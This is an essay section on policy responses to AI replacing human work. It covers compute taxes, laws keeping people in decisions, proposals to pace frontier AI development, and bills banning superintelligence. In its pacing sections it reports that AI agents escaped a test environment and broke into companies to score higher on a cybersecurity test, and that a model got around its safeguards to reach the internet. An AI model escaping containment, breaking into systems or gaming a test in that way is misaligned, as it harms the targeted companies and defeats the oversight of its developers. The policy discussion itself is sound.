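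**Taxes on capital or compute.** A tax on capital redistributes part of the owners' income to everyone else, but owners can move their investments abroad. Compute might be easier to tax, because data centres are harder to hide than profits. In Restrepo's model, the owners of compute would bear this tax and wages would stay the same, as long as the amount of compute didn't change. The owners couldn't pass the tax on, because firms already pay what the compute is worth to them.

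If a country taxes data centres, companies can build the next one abroad and still serve the same customers over the internet. The country could instead tax its residents' use of data centres, wherever they are, but its firms would then pay more for machine work than foreign competitors do. Countries could agree on a common tax, though such agreements are fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large companies, but the United States later negotiated an exemption from much of it for its own companies.

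### Keeping people in charge

A law can reserve a decision for people even when a machine would make it better or more cheaply. In September 2026, California banned employers from relying solely on AI to decide to fire someone. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

Such laws do little unless people pay attention to each decision. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At ten minutes per claim, the same work would have occupied about 150 full-time doctors. A manager who confirms an algorithm's list of dismissals at that speed might satisfy a law that requires a human decision, but the employees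 would gain very little protection.

Courts can close some of these gaps. In 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Legislators could require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each case, or make a named person liable for mistakes. Such rules would make the human's role real, but the extra cost would give firms more reason to evade the law, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

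These laws address the fourth claim. They could preserve people's influence over courts, workplaces and armies even if machines did everything else. California's ban shows that a single state can adopt such a law. Acting alone is much harder where speed decides who wins, as in war, because an army that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gain from that promise, since neither wants to be destroyed by a computer error, but neither can easily check that the other keeps it.

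### Gaining time

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development so society could prepare.

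A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter doesn't demand a slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) adds that they wanted the effort to be international. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

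The employees turned to the government because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race. Each will still race whatever the other does, because racing wins customers from a slow rival and limits the losses to a fast one. Both then end up with the result they wanted to avoid. They could escape if each could check that the other had slowed down and somebody punished cheating. Competition law makes this harder, because it generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products.

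Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had two reasons for writing it. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

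1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with access similar to an employee's, and check that it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips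 and chipmaking equipment to China. This may make the third step harder, since China would have to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

Anthropic adopted the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the plan. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted that research itself would slow, and thought companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse, but not from a system that escaped during training or testing.

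Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay, Alberto says President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to keep China out of the governance of AI. The American and Chinese governments had nevertheless agreed by the end of September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It encourages outside checks on AI companies, but nobody can enforce it in court.

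### What the companies did next

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian news report, says six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic employees since mid-October. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so pacing had not stopped it from launching more capable models.

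On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a possible law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit the model to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to develop its successors and meet safety thresholds before making models more capable.

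Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for a law. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, though smaller experiments continued. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model can help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time. The law Amodei has in mind might require 60 to 90 days.

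Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days and can't start on the next until a waiting period is over. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 16 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait would double it. If the length of task that AI can complete would otherwise double every 3.6 months, it would double about every 4.2 months with a 14-day wait and every 7.2 months with a 90-day wait. Both figures overstate the effect, because researchers could use the previous model during the wait. The 14-day wait is best seen as a test of whether such a rule can work.

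Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, saying that nothing in the plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Karpf had objected in September that a company winning the race should not set its speed. These are good reasons to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports from now on. Still, the six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public.

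Whether any of this becomes law depends mostly on the US federal government. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill, but Trump could veto it. Even a strong American law would cover only companies that the United States can regulate. That might be enough for a slowdown of a few years, because American companies are ahead, but a longer one would need China's cooperation.

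Pacing would delay the first two of the six claims from coming true, but it would not permanently block any of them. Its main purpose is to reduce a risk outside that chain, that misaligned AI kills people who still have jobs. A company can embed evaluators or wait two weeks on its own, but it can't hold back for years without losing its place to a less careful competitor. Even a safe machine would take people's wages if it did everything for less than a person costs. In the lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects governments to make much of their AI policy during emergencies, such as the discovery of flaws in the internet's software. If he is right, governments may use the time gained by pacing to deal with those emergencies and leave ownership and voting power for later.

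### Would a ban on superintelligence prevent replacement?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, and would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. If every country paused together, only the first objection would disappear.

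OpenAI proposed a milder limit on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that they expect this limit to change over time. It is unclear how anyone would measure the limit, given that it is already hard to keep tests up to date with existing models.

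Either limit could reduce the danger of losing control to a system that people can't understand. But machines could replace people completely without being superintelligent, if they matched people at every job for less money. Such machines might be legal under the strictest ban now before Congress, depending on how legislators defined superintelligence.
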